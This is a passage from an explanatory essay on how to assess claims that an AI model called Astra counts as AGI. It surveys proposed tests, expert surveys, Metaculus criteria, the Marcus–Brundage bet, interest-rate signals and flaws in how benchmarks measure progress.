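Brockman knows far more about Astra than outsiders do. He also no longer has a contractual reason to declare AGI early or late, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft has dropped the terms that a declaration would trigger. This removes one source of bias, but it also means that a declaration doesn't commit the company to anything.

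Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, which would cost his employer money. This suggests he sincerely thinks the models are powerful, though a system can be dangerous without being general.

Experts are most useful when they report specific observations, because readers can judge these for themselves. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This was a single task with an older model, so it proves little.

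### Astra and the tests that researchers had proposed

A week after the launch, the AGI Society tried to supply the missing standard by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades.

| Kind of test | Example | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar games | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Advanced mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% |
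| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| Work at a command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Automating business tasks | AutomationBench | 41.4% |
| Conversation | Turing test | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Originality | Lovelace test | Results from earlier GPT models only |
| Physical tasks | Wozniak's coffee test | Would require a robot as well |

Only the first two rows are near the maximum. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't belong in the table because it came from a different OpenAI model.

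Several older proposals require a machine with a body, such as the Piaget-MacGyver Room, where it must solve any problem people can set using the objects in a room. Others are more abstract, such as the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which places a system in automatically generated environments and adjusts to its speed and level. The Society says that Astra has not been tested on many of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

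Results from earlier models are a reasonable stand-in if abilities only ever improve, but developers train each new model differently. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test only when it had a carefully chosen persona. Nobody has run the test on Astra, so it's uncertain whether it would pass with the same persona. The comparison therefore neither supports nor refutes the two executives. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

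### Two questions to thousands of researchers

Surveys reduce the influence of any one person's interests. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 when AI would reach various milestones. The researchers had all published in leading AI conferences or journals.

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about feasibility, not how quickly employers would adopt the machines.

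| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. One possible explanation is that the question about occupations makes people think of a particular job, such as surgeon or AI researcher, and imagine everything that could go wrong, while "every task" is too abstract to bring many of the difficult ones to mind.

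A government that relied on the first answer in 2023 would have expected to have 24 years to prepare, while one that relied on the second would have expected 93. The answers also change over time. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median for every task was 2060, 13 years later than in the 2023 survey.

The surveys also covered narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2023, respondents thought it would take more than two decades for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium problems, but it took three years. The Riemann proof doesn't quite meet a strict reading of the milestone, because a number theorist guided Claude, but on any reading the forecast was off by about 20 years. Although the respondents were experts on AI, they put mathematics among the last of the milestones, perhaps because it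 is so hard for people. Few of them can have foreseen how much models would gain from software that checks every step of a proof.

The forecast for music was closer. Respondents gave AI an even chance of producing, by 2028, a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a popular musician. AI can already match an ordinary recording, but imitating a particular star for her own fans is harder. The 2016 version of the survey asked about a top-40 hit instead. In November 2025 an AI-made track called "Walk My Walk" topped Billboard's chart for country digital sales, but that takes only a few thousand downloads, so the ranking is weak evidence of what AI can do.

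The 2016 respondents also expected an AI to write a New York Times bestseller by about 2049. That milestone is hard to check, since an author who relied on AI has good reason to hide it. Sales also depend on publicity and the author's fame, so a mediocre AI novel with a celebrity's name on the cover could reach the list before a much better one.

### What has to happen for a Metaculus question to resolve

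Forecasting websites try to avoid vague endpoints by specifying in advance what would count. On Metaculus, people give probabilities or dates, and the site settles each question by its written criteria. Two of its best-known questions, both from 2020, are about AGI. The easier one is about a "weakly general" system, and the harder one is about a general system. Each requires a single system to meet four criteria.

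| Question | Criterion | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Models have passed similar tests with a persona, but the Loebner contest has ended |
| Weak | Score 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | GPT-4 came close in 2023, and developers have since mostly stopped reporting such tests |
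| Weak | Beat 75% of students in SAT mathematics, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Models are easily good enough, but have probably seen far more exams |
| Weak | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Plausible for current models, but guides to this 1984 game are all over the internet |
| Strong | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio | Jones and Bergen's longest conversations were 15 minutes of text |
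| Strong | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions | Depends on robots |
| Strong | Average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each | Models have reached the average, but mistakes in the answer key make some subjects harder to pass |
| Strong | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Models now solve much harder problems |

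When a question has several criteria, the last one to be met determines the date. For the strong question, that is probably assembling the model car, so a forecast that appears to be about general intelligence is largely about robot hands. If engineers solved everything except fine assembly, the question would remain unresolved even though the system could do nearly all office work.

The weak question has the opposite problem. A system could meet all four criteria and still be unable to remember what happened last week, because none of them tests long-term memory. The question's resolution could also be delayed for trivial reasons. Companies have little to gain from testing their best model on a 40-year-old video game, and outsiders cannot check how many SAT exams are in its training data. A strict moderator might therefore never accept a system that a lenient one would have accepted years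 ago.

Despite these problems, the questions are still useful because they record what informed people in 2020 thought would be convincing evidence of AGI, and a sudden change in the forecasts can show that people have learned something. But a headline such as "forecasters expect AGI by [year]" leaves out the criteria, which matter more than the year.

Forecasters who set their own criteria face the same problem. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a bet by the programmer Victor Taelin that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. He lost the bet, but other companies' models have since proved theorems in Lean that he surely couldn't, and hardly anybody would accept this alone as AGI. The same list includes a researcher who thought it 60% likely that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium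 problem in 2025, a prediction that was also wrong, but by only nine months.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus has a more demanding list. In Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as decided by a panel of judges. The tasks are to:

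- follow a new film, including the plot twists and when to laugh
- read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it
- write short biographies and obituaries without making anything up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can verify
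- write Pulitzer-calibre books
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.

Marcus would donate $2,000 to charity if he lost, and Brundage would donate $20,000 if he lost. At these odds, the bet is worth making for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least 91%. Other people were much less confident in him. In January 2025, before most of the progress described here, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

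AI has made much progress on some of the tasks. The Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem makes "arbitrary proofs" look achievable. Astra learns the small, turn-based games of ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as people, but "almost any" video game also includes fast games with realistic graphics. "Bug-free" is a stricter standard than it sounds, because ordinary programs have no equivalent of Lean's kernel to check them, and one mistake in 10,000 lines would mean failure.

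Brundage can miss only two tasks, so even if AI does everything else perfectly, he needs it to complete at least one of the last three, which call for a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. A discovery is his best chance, though the result could depend on how the judges interpret that task's wording. If they count mathematics, the proofs of 2026 are certainly important enough. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the task requires "little or no human involvement", so the Riemann proof might not qualify. The Navier–Stokes proof might be a better candidate.

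Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The bet's announcement partly supports this objection, since it says that Marcus took the list from two of his essays, one on AGI and one on matching leading humans. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the well-educated adult standard, but very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. If AI completes the seven more ordinary tasks and none of the others, Marcus will win, even though that result would be compatible with AGI by that standard.

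A win for Brundage would also not necessarily show that any one system is general, because the bet refers to "AI systems" in the plural. One program could write the legal briefs while another played the games. The AGI Society nevertheless describes eight successes as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Marcus used stricter wording when he forecast that "no single system" would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

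### What investors seem to expect

Financial markets are also a kind of bet, with far more at stake, but share prices reflect too many things to show whether investors believe a claim about AGI. When American markets reopened after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Investors might have doubted Huang, or they might have thought that AGI was real but that competition would keep profits low. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that traders often sell Nvidia to raise money for other AI shares.

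Halperin prefers real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to the real rate. If investors believed the AI executives who predict growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%, but they are far below that. Higher rates could lower Nvidia's share price, because they make future profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $82 now at a rate of 2%, but $39 at 10%.

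Real interest rates have risen three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. But the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term government bond yields tended to fall by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. Halperin thinks yields fell because the models disappointed investors. The models could also have frightened investors into buying safe assets.

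Interest rates can show only how investors expect AI to affect the economy. If investors thought a system matching an educated adult had already arrived but would take decades to change how businesses work, rates would hardly move. Those expectations could also be wrong, and bond buyers may know less about AI than the researchers who misjudged the Millennium problems.

### The measurements behind the forecasts

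A forecaster can plot AI's past progress and extend the line instead of asking people for a date. Costa (2026) tried to do this in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and concluded that the public data wasn't good enough. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its method is easy to follow.

Costa collected public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 to relate the computing power used to train each system to its METR time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do. He found a training estimate for 43 systems and a horizon for 26, but only seven had both. The gaps depended largely on whether developers had released the weights. All 35 systems with released weights had a training estimate but no horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had no training estimate, including every closed system from 2026. A forecaster who wants to know how ability increases with computing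 power therefore has to rely on seven mostly older systems whose developers disclosed enough information.

He also counted the sources of 71 quantitative results and found that 52 of them, or 73%, came from METR. If METR's tasks are unrepresentative in some way, most of the evidence shares the flaw. The 73% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, partly because Costa chose systems for an analysis that needed METR's data. The 52 results also appear to be two for each of the 26 systems, one at a 50% success rate and one at 80%. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to about 58%, which is still high.

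Costa's third finding is that revising a test can change the measured rate of progress. METR revised its task set in early 2026, and seven systems have horizons under both versions. Costa found that a graph of the new horizons against the old, on logarithmic scales, has a slope of 1.206. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision had changed every horizon by the same proportion. With a slope of 1.206, a doubling under the old version corresponds to growth of about 2.3 times under the new one. If horizons had been doubling every seven months by the old measure, they would double about every 5.8 months by the new one, without any change in the models. Joining the two series into one line would therefore make progress appear to speed up at the join.

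This estimate is rough because it rests on only seven systems. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the true effect could be tiny. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take roughly 31 systems tested on both versions, if the new systems resembled the old ones. He also treats the old scores as exact, although they aren't.

Comparing MMLU with a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, raises a further problem, because the result depends on which of two scales is used, and neither is simply the right one. For the six models tested on both, Costa found a slope of 1.31 when he compared the percentages directly, which suggests that MMLU-Pro stretches the differences between models. The slope was 0.98 when he first converted the percentages to the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which suggests that MMLU-Pro is only harder.

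Changes in procedure can have similar effects. OpenAI reported 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, while Snorkel AI reported 73.1% on version 1.1. A chart that mixed the two scores would show the same model improving by about 14 points.

Costa writes that, at present, "the most precise part of many frontier-AI forecasts may be the date". He wants forecasters to state which version of a test they used, how they linked it to earlier ones and how much their sources depend on each other, and then to check their method against past data.

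### Why benchmark points are not units of progress

Even on a test that never changed, equal gains in score would not reliably reflect equal gains in ability. The tenth point may take much more or less ability than the ninetieth, depending on which questions the makers happened to include.

Suppose mathematics problems come in five levels of difficulty, and a series of models masters one more level each year. Test X has 20 problems at each level. Test Y has 5, 10, 60, 15 and 10 problems at levels one to five.

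| Year | Levels mastered | Score on Test X | Score on Test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 15% |
| 3 | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The same models improve steadily on Test X, but on Test Y their scores jump in the third year and then rise more slowly. Someone who saw only the first two years of Test Y results might forecast that AI would need most of another decade to reach 90%. Even Test X measures progress fairly only if each level is an equal step, and nobody knows how to establish that.

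The rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam from 8% to 74% in less than two years therefore doesn't mean that AI is three-quarters of the way to any milestone. Scores on the ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues don't measure distance either, even though a score of 100 is supposed to mean AGI. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 reaches 100 in early 2029, but it doesn't indicate whether models will get a working long-term memory next month or in 20 years.

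Scores are still useful for comparing models. If one model scores well above another on the same test under the same conditions, it is probably better at whatever the test measures. Researchers can also check whether a model can now do a specific task that it couldn't do before, without giving it a score.

Measures are safer to plot when their units come from outside the test, such as the hours a person would need for a task, the money an agent earns, or how much faster people work with its help. A reader who has never seen the tasks can still understand a jump from one hour to two. These units aren't perfect either, but they give readers something definite to dispute in a forecast, such as whether software that can finish a month's programming could also run a school.
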